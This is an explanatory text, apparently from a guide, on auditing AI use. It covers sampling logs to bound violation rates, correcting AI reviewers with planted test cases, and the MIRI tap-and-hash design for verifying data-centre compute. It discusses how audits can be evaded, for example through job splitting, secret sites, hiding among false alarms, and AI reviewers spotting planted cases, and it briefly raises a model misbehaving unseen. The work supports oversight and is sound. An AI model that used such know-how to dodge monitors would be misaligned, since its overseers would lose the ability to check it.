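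An auditor who checks 5% of an endpoint's records at random has a 5% chance of catching a single violation. If there are 59 violations and each has an independent 5% chance of being in the sample, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.95⁵⁹, or about 95%. Random sampling therefore works reasonably well for detecting a customer who breaks a rule every day, but it is unlikely to find a single agent run that broke into another company's network. Ruling out a violation rate of one in a million with 95% confidence would take about three million randomly sampled records with no violations.

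Kaur measures how much a clean result should change an auditor's mind. Suppose an auditor thinks a model is equally likely to give harmful answers 1% of the time or 0.5% of the time. After 520 harmless answers, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to 7%. If the two possible rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same result lowers the probability of the higher rate only to 44%. With these lower rates, a single harmful answer among the 520 would instead raise that probability from 50% to 61%.

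More sensitive tests help more than larger samples when violations are rare. In one of Kaur's invented examples, a test provokes harm from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of safe ones. If it provokes no harm, the probability that the model is unsafe falls from 50% to 10%. A passive test of the 0.1% rate would need about 4,400 prompts to lower the probability as much. If the test also provoked harm from 90% of safe models, its result would not change the probability that the model is unsafe.

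An auditor of records can do the equivalent by searching everything instead of sampling. An automated filter that reads every record and recognises 60% of violations has a 60% chance of catching a lone violation, twelve times the chance from checking 5% of records perfectly. The auditor can also follow up tips or ask the operator to block the action.

A clean sample also doesn't rule out types of failure that nobody has seen yet. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next record shows a new type is the number of types seen exactly once, divided by the number of records. If six types have each appeared once in 1,000 agent runs, the chance that the next run shows a new type is about 0.6%. Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, turn this idea into an upper limit that a developer can inspect after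 every test. On records of real coding-agent sessions, their limit was tighter than a Good–Turing limit adjusted for repeated inspection. The limit applies only to how often new failures occur, so a catastrophic failure that happens once in a million runs could still be undiscovered.

### Finding violations and estimating their rate

Ruling out a rate takes far fewer records than measuring one. Stevenson calculates that a vet who expects 15% of cattle to be infected must test 545 animals to estimate the infection rate to within a fifth of its value. By the same formula, an auditor would need about 9,500 records to estimate a 1% violation rate that precisely, but only 299 clean records to rule it out.

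The two aims also favour different records. Suppose channel A has 9,000 records with a 1% violation rate and channel B has 1,000 with a 20% rate. Together they contain 290 violations, an overall rate of 2.9%. The auditor has time to check 500 records and takes 400 from B and 100 from A because they suspect B. On average, they find 80 violations in B and one in A, so 16.2% of the checked records contain a violation, more than five times the true rate.

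*Inverse-probability weighting* corrects this by letting each checked record stand for the unchecked ones like it. A record in A had a 1 in 90 chance of being drawn, so it counts as 90. A record in B had a 40% chance, so it counts as 2.5. The estimated number of violations is 1 × 90 + 80 × 2.5 = 290, which gives the correct rate of 2.9%. In general, if πᵢ is the probability that the auditor draws record i, the estimate is

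(1/N) × Σ 1/πᵢ, summed over the violations found,

where N is the number of records in the log. This is *stratified sampling*: the auditor divides the records into groups, draws at random within each and weights the results by group size.

| Records from A | Records from B | Violations found | Raw rate | Weighted rate | Typical error of weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 100 | 20% | None | Unknown |
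| 100 | 400 | 81 | 16.2% | 2.9% | 0.92 points |
| 346 | 154 | 34 | 6.9% | 2.9% | 0.58 points |
| 450 | 50 | 14.5 | 2.9% | 2.9% | 0.71 points |

The third row uses *Neyman allocation*, which gives each group a share of the sample in proportion to

(number of records) × √(v(1 − v)).

The square root measures how much outcomes vary, and it is largest when half of the records contain violations. The products are about 896 for A and 400 for B, so A gets 69% of the sample. This split gives the most precise estimate, but the auditor finds fewer than half as many violations as under the targeted plan. If checks cost more in one group, the auditor also divides each group's product by the square root of its cost per check.

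Neyman allocation requires the rates that the audit is meant to measure, so *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* estimates them roughly with a random pilot. In a simulation with 500,000 agent runs, the variance of the estimate with the pilot was 1.8% above that of the ideal allocation, compared with 7.7% for auditing every run with equal probability. With 20,000 runs, the pilot had almost no benefit. The method's minimum audit probability keeps a channel in the sample even if no violations are found there during the pilot.

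Weighting works only if every record had a known, nonzero chance of being audited, which the exploration reserve provides. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lets these probabilities depend on everything the auditor has learned so far, but the auditor must fix each one before seeing the result. A record the auditor was certain to check because of a tip has a weight of 1. Very small probabilities are risky because one finding can dominate the estimate. In the targeted plan above, each violation found in A adds 0.9 percentage points to the estimate.

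The same weighting helps with agent runs that users stop before the outcome is clear. In *How Efficient Is Your Agent?*, Lotan, Feldman and Romano (2026) continue a random selection of stopped runs in a sandbox and weight the results by the chance of selection. They measure how many steps an agent needs to succeed, but an auditor could use the same method to measure violations that appear late in a run.

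### Looking at the results before the audit ends

The sample sizes above assume that the auditor chooses n in advance. Suppose the true rate is 1%, and an auditor plans 299 checks but finds one violation. A plan for 473 checks could have ruled out 1% despite one violation, so the auditor checks another 174 records, finds no more violations and announces that the rate is below 1%. With this procedure, the chance of a wrong announcement is 7.6%, of which 5.0% comes from finding no violations in the first 299 checks and 2.6% from the extension. Each further extension would raise this chance. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that an analyst who checks a standard test after every observation is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually.

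*Anytime-valid* methods limit the chance of ever being wrong, however often the auditor looks. To test whether the rate is at least 1%, the auditor makes a series of imaginary bets, starting with a stake of 1 unit. Each clean record multiplies the stake by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each violation multiplies it by 0.1. If the rate really is 1% or more, the bets make no profit on average, and the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 units. If it does reach 20, the auditor can stop and rule out a rate of 1% or more. This takes 332 records with no violations, or 587 with one. Samples fixed in advance need fewer records, 299 and 473, but anytime-valid methods let the auditor stop at any point or keep going. Testing every possible rate in this way and keeping those whose stake is below 20 gives an interval.

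*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (November 2026 version) reports a simulation of 200 streams of up to 3,000 agent runs each. After every run, the program calculated an ordinary 95% interval and an anytime-valid one. The ordinary intervals contained the true rate after every run in only 53.5% of streams, compared with 99.5% for the anytime-valid intervals. The anytime-valid intervals were wider on average after the final run.

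This guarantee holds only if the expected rate stays the same throughout. One unchanged agent on independently drawn tasks meets this condition. The condition fails if the developer updates the agent, if several agents share the stream, or if the tasks come in related clusters. Audited channels often change in these ways. Suppose an endpoint has a 1% violation rate for four weeks and 5% in the fifth. The average is 1.8%, and a narrow interval around it would not include the rate for any of the five weeks.

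An auditor who knows about a change can start a new interval from that date. The auditor can also wait until the week is over and sample records at random, with replacement, from the finished log. The share of violations in that log can no longer change, but the conclusion covers only that week.

Zhou and colleagues study auditors who choose every case by judgement, without known selection probabilities. Such auditors can't estimate an average rate, but they can test whether any sizeable group of cases falls below a performance threshold. In one experiment, an automated auditor examined a language model that extracted social information from 81 clinical notes. The model agreed with human reviewers 88% of the time overall, but its accuracy ranged from 58% to 100% across 28 categories. The auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories and needed fewer cases than every auditor with a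 fixed sampling plan, except one that was told in advance where the model was weak.

Passing such an audit is much weaker evidence than failing it. In another experiment, with simulated faults, the fixed plans often passed models with a weakness because they rarely covered the place where the weakness was. A pass shows that a model is sound throughout only if the auditor's search would eventually find any weakness that exists, which is hard for a team with a few weeks on site to establish.

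### Human review alongside AI labels

An auditor can have an AI reviewer label every record, then use human checks on a sample to correct the total. Suppose the AI reviewer flags 5% of 10,000 records. People then check a random 500, of which the AI reviewer flagged 25, and find violations in 15 of the 500. The AI reviewer overstated the rate in this sample by 10/500, or two percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 3%. If some records were more likely to go to human review, the auditor weights each difference between the AI and human labels by the inverse of that record's probability of being chosen. Poor AI labels make this estimate less precise but don't bias it.

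Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, calculates how many human reviews this takes. Let R² be the share of the variation in human ratings that the AI labels predict. If AI labels cover N records and people review a share π of them, the estimate is as precise as one from n* human reviews alone, where

1/n* = (1/N) × [1 + (1 − R²)(1 − π)/π].

If AI labels predict human judgments with an R² of 0.7, then 65 human reviews combined with 2,000 AI labels give an estimate as precise as 200 human reviews alone. Adding more AI labels can reduce the 65 only to 60, because the share of the 200 reviews still needed can't fall below 1 − R², or 30%.

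Directing reviews to the records that AI handles badly can save more. In Kim's example of two groups of 500 records, R² is 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. The best split takes 94 human reviews, only 7% fewer than the simplest plan, which reviews the same share of both groups and takes about 101. A bad split takes 195.

Tests with real data also show fairly modest savings. Gao and colleagues sent people the cases whose human labels were hardest to predict. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare models' answers, this method needed about 870 human labels to reach a given precision, while the best rival method needed 1,100. Their guarantee assumes that the mix of cases never changes. In *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics*, Ye, Lyu and Tao (2026) use a version of Neyman's rule that accounts for each task's importance and cost, and they learn each task's difficulty as labels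 arrive. Compared with equal allocation, this saved up to 22.7% of human labels on synthetic data but only 4.5% in a real survey with 68 questions.

Suppose violations are rare, occurring in 1% of records, and an AI reviewer catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 2% of harmless records. Most of its flags are then false, so R² is only 0.22. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises against using an AI judge at all below 0.2. The auditor gains much more from uneven sampling in this case. Neyman allocation would give the flagged records 22% of the human reviews, although they make up only 2.8% of all records. The auditor would then need about a third as many reviews as with a simple random sample.

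### Measuring the reviewer's mistakes

An AI reviewer's error rates can differ between kinds of record. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* cites an earlier analysis, which it did not rerun, of three AI judges that decided whether web agents had completed their tasks. The judges recognised between 84% and 88% of the real successes on the shortest third of runs, and between 18% and 48% on the longest third. The analysis doesn't show that length caused the drop, and recognising success is a different task from spotting violations. Still, tests on short records may not show how well a reviewer works on long ones.

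Auditors who correct for a reviewer's errors need the right error rates. If the reviewer flags a share f of records, wrongly flags a share a of harmless ones and catches a share d of violations, the true rate is

(f − a) ÷ (d − a).

If a reviewer flags 4% of runs, wrongly flags 2% of compliant runs and catches 80% of violations, the estimated violation rate is 2.6%. If it catches only 40% of violations, the estimate rises to 5.3%. Taking a majority vote of several AI reviewers doesn't reliably help, because if each reviewer is usually wrong about long runs, the vote will be wrong about them even more often. Reviewers built on the same model may also make the same mistakes.

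*Planted test cases* measure d directly. The auditor writes records with known violations, mixes them with real ones and counts how many the reviewer flags. Planted harmless records measure false alarms in the same way. If 1% of real records contained violations, finding 50 violations for this purpose would take about 5,000 human reviews. Auditors who use AI reviewers, as METR does, can also plant new cases whenever the reviewer's model or instructions change.

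Suppose a reviewer catches 45 of 50 planted violations. The estimated catch rate is 90%, with a 95% interval from 78% to 97%. To show with 95% confidence that they catch at least 95% of such violations, a reviewer would have to catch 59 out of 59. The number 59 comes from the clean-sample formula, with misses in place of violations.

The auditor can include this uncertainty in the final claim. Suppose the reviewer examines 500 random records and finds no violations. With a 2.5% chance of error allowed for the sample, the rate of violations that this reviewer can detect is below 0.735%. With another 2.5% allowed for the planted cases, the reviewer catches at least 78% of violations. Dividing 0.735% by 0.78 gives an upper limit of 0.94% on the total violation rate at 95% confidence, compared with 0.6% if the reviewer were perfect.

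The result depends on how closely planted cases resemble real violations. Auditors can plant only the kinds of violation they can imagine, and an AI reviewer may notice that a record looks artificial. Auditors should match planted cases to real records in length, language and tools, and calculate d separately for long and short records. People also need to check a random sample of the records the reviewer passed, because this is the only way to find kinds of violation that nobody thought to plant.

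### What an audit report has to state

An audit that reports no violations may have checked 20 records or 20,000. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems, converts such counts into upper limits on the true rate. It found no false signals in 20 components, which still allowed a rate of up to 13.9%, and it limited the claim to the kinds of component tested. An audit report can treat violations the same way. The table lists what readers need to recalculate the claim, using 500 clean records as an example.

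| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Rule and definition of a violation | Requests for working malware that the model answered |
| Log, unit and dates | All 80,000 requests to one endpoint, 5 to 11 October |
| Exclusions | Two accounts whose records the auditor could not open |
| Selection | Simple random draw with equal probabilities; no targeted records |
| Number checked | 500 requests from 500 accounts |
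| Reviewer | One AI reviewer; people confirmed every flag |
| Reviewer's errors | Caught 45 of 50 planted violations of similar length |
| Findings | No confirmed violations |
| Stopping rule | Sample size fixed in advance; one look at the results |
| Changes during the period | No new model version or safeguard |
| Claim | Under 0.94% of requests in this log were violations, at 95% confidence |

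## Planning audits of data centres and compute clusters

An upper limit on the violations in one endpoint's log doesn't cover chips whose work never reached that log. A data-centre auditor must therefore decide which sites to visit, which clusters to fit with recording equipment, and which recorded workloads to recheck. The order matters because a workload record is of little use until the auditor knows which machines produced it.

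### Sites, clusters and workloads

Chips are easier to check than most things about AI because, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), computing resources are measurable and only a few companies have large amounts of them. On a visit, inspectors can count the chips, compare the count with the operator's inventory, trace the cables and read the power meters. The count limits how much computing the site could have done, but it doesn't show what the computing was for, because the same chips can answer customers' requests one day and train a forbidden model the next.

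| Level | Evidence | Main cost | Readiness in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site visit | Chip counts, power use, cabling | Inspector-days, intrusion on the operator | Usable now |
| Equipment on a cluster | Network records, job logs | Buying, installing and guarding the equipment | Parts are on sale, but a system for rival states is still a design |
| Rechecked workload | Repeated computation | Spare chips, detailed records of the original run | Small demonstrations for answering requests; training is harder |

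*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classes site inspection as deployable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) rates it as established but invasive. It rates video inspection as less invasive, with most of the intrusion occurring during set-up. Auditing the capacity that cloud providers supply to customers is still novel. The paper also suggests that checking where exported chips went would be a useful trial of methods for a wider agreement on AI.

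An auditor choosing which clusters to fit with recording equipment needs to know how much computing would matter. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes a compute threshold, the amount of computing above which a violation becomes possible, and all computing above it has to be verified. An operator can try to stay below the threshold by splitting one large job into several small ones. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, propose detecting this with capabilities that cloud providers can realistically be assumed to have. An auditor who instruments every large cluster should still instrument a few small ones, chosen at random, and compare job logs between sites to find pieces of the same run.

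An auditor who samples jobs from a log with equal probability can miss the most important one. Suppose a log lists 100,000 jobs, and a single forbidden training run used 5% of the GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip working for one hour). If the auditor draws 100 jobs, the chance of picking that run is 0.1%. Drawing 100 GPU-hours at random and looking up the job that used each one raises the chance to over 99%.

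### MIRI's system, step by step

The most detailed public design for the second and third levels comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Cankaya's *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* describes equipment that two rival states could add to existing data centres. The design assumes that the operator wants to break the agreement secretly and that the inspector wants to steal the operator's models and data.

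The design relies on hashes, which are short strings of digits calculated from data. Changing the data changes the hash, and in practice nobody can recover the data from the hash or find different data that produces the same one. The design also uses network taps, devices that copy the traffic passing through a cable. Taps are already common outside AI. For example, the German stock exchange operator Deutsche Börse used 60 taps to record trading traffic in Frankfurt.

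For a request to a model, the process runs as follows:

1. The request enters a group of servers through a tapped cable, and the answer leaves the same way. The tap hashes everything that passes, without interpreting it.
2. The hashes leave through an optical fibre that splits in two, so that the operator and the inspector receive the same ones. Both sides store them and note when they arrived.
3. The operator calculates the hashes again from its own copy of the traffic, to confirm that the tap sent out nothing else.
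4. The operator keeps the original data and writes a manifest, a list of what each stretch of hashes contains.
5. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random and sends them over a one-way link to an isolated set of computers inside the data centre.
6. The operator gives those computers the matching data, the manifest entries and the details needed to repeat the work.
7. Each side's own computers check the data against the hashes, repeat the computation and look for broken rules.
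8. The two sides' computers compare verdicts. If they agree, a minimal result goes to both sides. After a clean check, this could be just the hashes that the inspector picked.

The operator fails outright if the data is missing or doesn't match its hash. If the repeated computation gives a different output, the operator may have lied about the workload or there may have been a technical fault, so the mismatch leads to an investigation. If the two sides' computers produce different results, no result leaves the room, and the discrepancy is also investigated. The inspector could cause faults on purpose to leak information one bit at a time, so the two sides must agree in advance how many faults they will tolerate.

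Step 7 requires exact repetition, and chips can round numbers differently depending on the order of additions. The operator therefore has to record the chip type, the exact model weights, how the work was divided among chips, the software versions and the number of requests processed together. Only the last of these, a single number, changes from moment to moment.

Cankaya taps the outer links, which carry requests and answers, because the links between the chips carry far more data, and that data means little by itself. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a gateway device that would record a cluster's traffic in a similar way. Either approach fails if the servers can communicate by another route, so someone has to guard the building, watch who touches the machines and check for radio or acoustic signals.

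Cankaya also suggests timing how fast a server returns data that it claims to hold. A server reads its own memory in about 70 to 200 nanoseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two thousand nanoseconds. An inspector who fills all the memory with random data and then checks that it is still there leaves little room for hidden work.

Cankaya wants the equipment to cost less than 10% of the hardware it monitors, ideally less than 1%, and to take weeks or months to deploy. These are design targets, and several components in the draft are still open engineering problems.

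### Why the commitment comes before the draw

Storing a hash of a record with the other side is a *commitment*, which means the operator can keep the record private but can no longer change it. The operator has to make the commitment before the inspector chooses the sample.

Suppose a data centre has a million records, 1,000 of them forbidden, and the inspector asks for 3,000 at random. The sample will contain about three forbidden records on average, with a 95% chance of at least one. The operator could replace these with harmless records after the draw, and the inspector would find nothing. Collecting a hash of every record before the draw lets the inspector detect this, because a replacement won't match the original's hash.

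The draw must also be unpredictable. An operator who knew in advance which records the inspector would choose could commit to accurate records in those places and put the forbidden work elsewhere.

A commitment stops an operator from changing its account later, but an operator that hashed its own records could commit to a complete false set. In Cankaya's design, the tap produces the hashes from real traffic, which makes omissions much harder. The manifest is less secure because the operator writes it. The isolated computers check it, but it would still be sensible for the operator to also commit to the manifest before the draw, so that it can't wait to see which records the inspector picks and invent innocent explanations for only those.

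Early commitment also allows later checks. An inspector can re-examine old records with better software, and a cheater can't know what that software will detect. The operator must keep the data for as long as an inspector may re-examine it, and any penalty has to come soon enough to deter cheating.

### What a sample of proofs would establish

The isolated computers are the most exposed part of the design because the inspector's machines handle the operator's secrets there. Zero-knowledge proofs could replace them. These are cryptographic proofs that a computation ran as claimed, and they reveal nothing about the private data used. An appendix to the version of *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* posted for comment estimates how much computing this would take. It starts from a published measurement of about 803 seconds on one chip for each proof, using a fairly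 small language model, and assumes a fleet of 200,000 chips answering 17 billion requests a day.

| Chips making proofs | Share of fleet | Proofs a day | A clean day rules out a non-compliant share above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0005% | 110 | 2.7% |
| 100 | 0.05% | 11,000 | 0.028% |
| 1,000 | 0.5% | 108,000 | 0.0028% |

The last column comes from the clean-sample formula given earlier, so it depends on the number of proofs, not the size of the fleet. By the appendix's estimate, each proof would cost about ten times as much for a model 100 times larger.

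At 17 billion requests a day, 0.028% is still nearly five million. That may be too few to train a large model secretly, but it is enough for a fraud campaign. The proof shows only that the named model produced the answer, so someone still has to judge whether the answer helped commit fraud.

### Objections under the post

The discussion under the post focused on that judgement. Cankaya argues that random sampling works well against a cheater who must stay hidden, since being caught once is enough to deter it if the penalty is large. Several commenters replied that this holds only if a flag means cheating. Where the rule concerns the purpose of the work, Cankaya expects AI systems to screen the records, and those systems will raise false alarms. If they screened a million harmless workloads a day with a false alarm rate of 0.1%, they would flag 1,000 a day. A cheater could then hide among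 the false alarms and wait for inspectors to start ignoring flags.

Cankaya recognises the difficulty and asks for testing to identify typical false alarms, plus an agreed procedure for investigating flags, but does not specify that procedure. The commenters seem right that this is the largest gap in the design. The gap is much smaller for a rule such as "run only models on an approved list", which a computer can check without judging anyone's purpose.

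Another commenter thought that exact repetition would require operators to rebuild and freeze much of their software, and would push serious work onto unmonitored machines. Cankaya answered that common software for running models already gives identical results under fixed conditions, and that he had tested this. The commenter accepted the point for answering requests but not for training. Each training step depends on the state left by the steps before it, so an inspector can't easily recheck a random one. Cankaya suggests starting with requests and relying on audits of finished models until methods for training are ready.

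Training spread over several data centres is also hard to audit, because the links between them carry enormous amounts of data. Cankaya expects future clusters to be large enough to make such runs unnecessary. If an operator insisted on one, the inspector could sample links at random without letting the operator know which.

One commenter wanted a cheaper method that could be used sooner. Cloud providers already collect readings that can help distinguish training from answering requests. A reading could trigger an inspection if it suggested training, even if it didn't prove it. This seems a good use of scarce inspectors while better equipment is being built. Someone else asked about a model that misbehaves without its operator's knowledge. Its traffic would match every hash, since the computation really took place, and the threat of a penalty might not influence the model.

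One objection was that the system covers only the data centres that have it. Cankaya agreed that secret data centres are a serious problem but left them out of the design, and thought the solutions were more political than technical.

### Auditing how a company divides its compute

A domestic auditor with access to a company's own logs does not need most of these methods. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies slow down by moving chips from improving their models to other uses, such as serving customers. To make this shift visible, each company would log all its GPU-hours with the chip type, the time and the fields below.

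| Workload | Who started it | What else the log records |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | Owner | Code and datasets; which agent started the job, and which jobs and agents it started |
| Serving customers | Customer's key or login | Model, tokens, transcript, whether the output feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | Internal key | The same, plus any AI research jobs launched |
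| Monitoring | Owner | Model, tokens, transcript, which workloads it monitors |

The log omits transcripts where a customer has an agreement that the company keeps no data.

The company then converts different chips into one unit, such as the equivalent of an Nvidia H100. The conversion rate can change the result. Suppose research uses 100 new chips and customers use 250 H100s. If a new chip counts as 2.5 H100s, research takes half of the total. If it counts as two, research takes 44%, even though no jobs have moved. Dean and Larsen therefore want companies to publish the rates.

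Next, AI classifiers and people sort the GPU-hours into work that improves models' capabilities and work that doesn't. Work that improves both capabilities and safety goes into the first group. That group includes training, generating data, experiments on algorithms and the internal use of models to support them. Dean and Larsen concede that it is hard to define precisely. The company also estimates idle GPU-hours, such as those of spare chips and new racks not yet switched on.

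In their example of a company that isn't slowing down, 64% of compute goes to capabilities research and another 2% to customer requests whose results feed into training. Serving other customers takes 19%, safeguards 4% and other research 4%, while the remaining 7% is idle. In their example with a slowdown, capabilities research falls to 20% and serving customers rises to 51%.

The company would publish these shares, perhaps every two weeks, together with its method, unresolved discrepancies and an estimated error rate. It would also describe about 30 projects from outside the capabilities group, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used, so that it gains nothing by splitting a large mislabelled project into many small ones. If mislabelled projects make up 10% of the compute used outside the capabilities group, the chance that at least one appears among 30 draws is 96%, but if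 they make up 1%, the chance falls to 26%. Even when one is drawn, someone has to recognise that it is mislabelled from a description that the company wrote.

A third-party auditor would verify the disclosure. The auditor could sensibly start by comparing the total GPU-hours in the log with the number the site's chips could provide. A site with 20,000 chips has 6.72 million GPU-hours available in a fortnight. If the log accounts for 6 million and the company reports 0.4 million as idle, nearly 5% is missing. Power readings can also test the idle figure, since chips that are switched off shouldn't use electricity.

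Dean and Larsen don't think the basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown. They claim that extra audit measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies had strong reasons to cheat. If that means six percentage points, a reported 20% for capabilities research could be as high as 26%. They want companies to make the disclosure first in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, then in financial filings or another channel where a false statement carries real liability.

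*How to pace the US frontier*, from AI Futures Project, suggests a rule that would spare auditors some of the work of sorting safety research from capabilities research. Companies would spend at least 70% of their compute on outside customers and 25% on safety research, and would publish nearly all the code and results of the safety research. A company that used the safety share for capabilities research would be paying for work that also benefited its competitors, so auditors could mainly check whether the work was public. Companies might keep their best methods out of safety research to avoid revealing them, so the proposal would start the safety share at around 5% and raise it if that worked.

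### Undeclared sites and the weakest part

Nuclear inspectors have dealt with undeclared sites for decades. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) describes the usual arrangement, in which states declare all their nuclear material and its location, and international inspectors regularly check those accounts on site. Under extra agreements called Additional Protocols, states also declare certain non-nuclear buildings, such as those next to a nuclear facility, and inspectors can visit them.

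Iraq showed why the second part was needed. Inspectors had been checking the country's declared material for years, and the accounts for it had been broadly in order, but after the 1991 Gulf War they discovered a secret weapons programme there.

A verification regime is about as strong as its weakest part, because a cheater chooses where to cheat. Suppose inspectors have a 90% chance of finding a forbidden run in an instrumented cluster, 50% in an ordinary cluster and 10% at a secret site. A cheater who can use any of them can pick the secret site and face only a 10% risk. Raising the chance of detection in instrumented clusters to 99% doesn't change that risk, but raising it at secret sites to 20% doubles it.

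The argument applies to alternative routes, but not to several obstacles on the same route, because each obstacle increases the total risk of discovery. Someone building a secret site has to obtain chips, connect a power supply and keep the staff quiet. If these steps carry independent risks of discovery of 10%, 20% and 30%, the total risk is about 50%. Setting up a secret site also takes much longer than falsifying a label in a job log, so a cheater in a hurry may prefer to falsify the label even though it is riskier.

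Work since 2023 has mostly strengthened the checks on declared sites. Cankaya's draft responds directly to a failure in nuclear arms control. Researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides of a treaty could trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple chips. Cankaya's design lets each side use its own computers and compare the answers. Less work has addressed secret sites. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* does not cover them, and neither does Cankaya's draft. The International Atomic Energy Agency can find traces of nuclear material in environmental samples, but a data centre leaves no comparable residue. Inspectors would have to rely on satellite images, electricity connections, chip sales and informants.

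The weakest part may be political rather than technical, since better taps don't help if nobody will act on what they record. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, criticises a plan for an international slowdown because the parties would still have to trust the first declarations, the inspectors, the classification rules and whoever settles disputes.

### Thirty inspector-days for twelve sites

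In an invented example, an inspectorate has 30 inspector-days a quarter for 12 declared sites, three large and nine smaller. A four-day visit has an 80% chance of finding a violation that lasts all quarter, and a two-day visit has a 60% chance. Each day spent searching for undeclared sites has a 2% chance of finding one if it exists.

| Part of the plan | Days | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Large declared sites | 12 | One four-day visit to each, on a random date |
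| Random visits | 10 | Two days at each of four smaller sites, and a two-day return to one large site |
| Search for undeclared sites | 8 | Power connections, satellite images, chip sales, visits to suspicious buildings |

Without the return visit, a large site that had just been inspected would face no further inspection that quarter. With it, the chance of finding a violation at a large site is 84%. At a smaller site the chance is 27%, because the site has a four-in-nine chance of being visited. If the violation continues for a year and each quarter's draw is independent, that rises to 71%. The chance of finding an undeclared site is 15% a quarter.

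The inspectorate should estimate the total chance of detection for each route to a violation before it moves inspectors. For example, undeclared sites look weakest, and moving two more days there from the smaller sites would make the chance of detection 18% at undeclared sites and 20% at smaller ones. But if checks on chip sales have a separate 20% chance of exposing a secret site, the total chance of detecting one is already 32% under the original plan. The smaller declared sites are then weaker, so the original plan is slightly better. These probabilities are guesses.

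Recording equipment works between visits, which changes how visits should be planned. If the inspectorate can install it at only some clusters, it should start with the large sites, where a run above the threshold is most likely. Visits there can then be shorter, with more of the time for checking cables and seals and less for reading logs, and inspectors can use the days saved to visit the smaller sites.

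### When one site's power use doubles

At the start of the next quarter, power use at Site 7, one of the smaller sites, rises from 20 to 40 megawatts. The operator has declared 20,000 chips. If each uses 1.5 kilowatts at full load, including its share of the cooling, the declared chips could use at most 30 megawatts, so heavier use of them can't explain the whole increase. The other 10 megawatts could power about 6,700 more chips. Heavier use of the declared chips could fully explain a rise from 14 to 28 megawatts.

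The jump may still have an innocent explanation, such as a late declaration or a new tenant with ordinary servers. Suppose the inspectorate had estimated a 2% chance of a violation at Site 7, and that such a jump occurs at half of the sites with a violation and 5% of those without one. The estimate then rises to 17%, which is enough to justify a four-day visit, though an innocent explanation is still much more likely.

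The four days come from the return visit to a large site and one visit to a smaller site. The inspectorate draws the sites for the three remaining short visits from the other eight smaller sites.

| Where a violation might be | Chance of finding it before | Chance after |
|---|---|---|
| A large site | 84% | 80% |
| Site 7 | 27% | 80% |
| Another smaller site | 27% | 23% |
| An undeclared site | 15% | 15% |

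The search days stay where they are because an operator could deliberately raise the power at one site to draw inspectors away from another. For the same reason, the inspectorate should limit how many days it moves in response to any single alarm. It also shouldn't announce that it has cancelled the return visit.

Whether inspectors should ask the operator for an explanation before visiting depends on the equipment at Site 7. If taps have already recorded the traffic, warning the operator does little harm, because the operator can't alter the hashes and the inspectors can still check last month's work. Without taps, the inspectors should visit before asking, since the operator might otherwise stop the job and delete its log.

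If the extra chips are legitimate and permanent, Site 7 joins the large sites. Inspecting four large sites takes 16 days and the search takes eight, which leaves six days for three short visits. The inspectorate can draw those visits from all twelve sites so that a large site could be visited again after its inspection, but this lowers each smaller site's chance of a visit from 38% to 25%. A sudden fall in a site's power use deserves as much attention as a rise, because the chips that were using the power may now be running at an undeclared site.

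## Planning audits of API endpoints and agent traffic

An inspector's list of large data centres stays accurate for months because each one takes a year or more to build, but a list of API channels can be wrong within days. Customers open and close accounts, developers replace the model behind an endpoint, and a reseller can pass on requests from thousands of people through a single account. Chips also stay in their racks for inspectors to count, whereas a provider may delete a customer's requests after a month or never store them.

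### The endpoint inventory and how long records last

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the documentation of four large providers as of May 2026. OpenAI keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, but some customers have arrangements that exclude their content from those logs or retain no data. Google's Vertex AI has a 90-day retention tier for abuse monitoring and a 60-day tier for certain models, including Claude Mythos.

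These retention periods limit when audits can happen. An auditor who reads a 30-day log once a quarter sees only a third of the quarter. Saving a small random sample every week until someone can read it covers the whole quarter with the same number of reviews, if the provider's privacy terms allow it. For customers with no retention, content can be checked only while the request is being processed. Afterwards, the auditor can see at most the account, the time and the number of tokens (the chunks of text that models process and providers bill for). An audit report should therefore state what share of traffic had no content left to review.

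A useful inventory has one row for each combination of endpoint, model version and account, with the dates it opened, changed and closed, and the date its records expire. Closed accounts should stay on the list until their records expire, because someone misusing a model has good reason to close the account quickly. When the model version changes, the auditor should reset the belief for that row, as described for changing channels. To look for missing rows, the auditor can compare the tokens in the inventory with the provider's billing totals, or with a compute disclosure log if the company publishes one.

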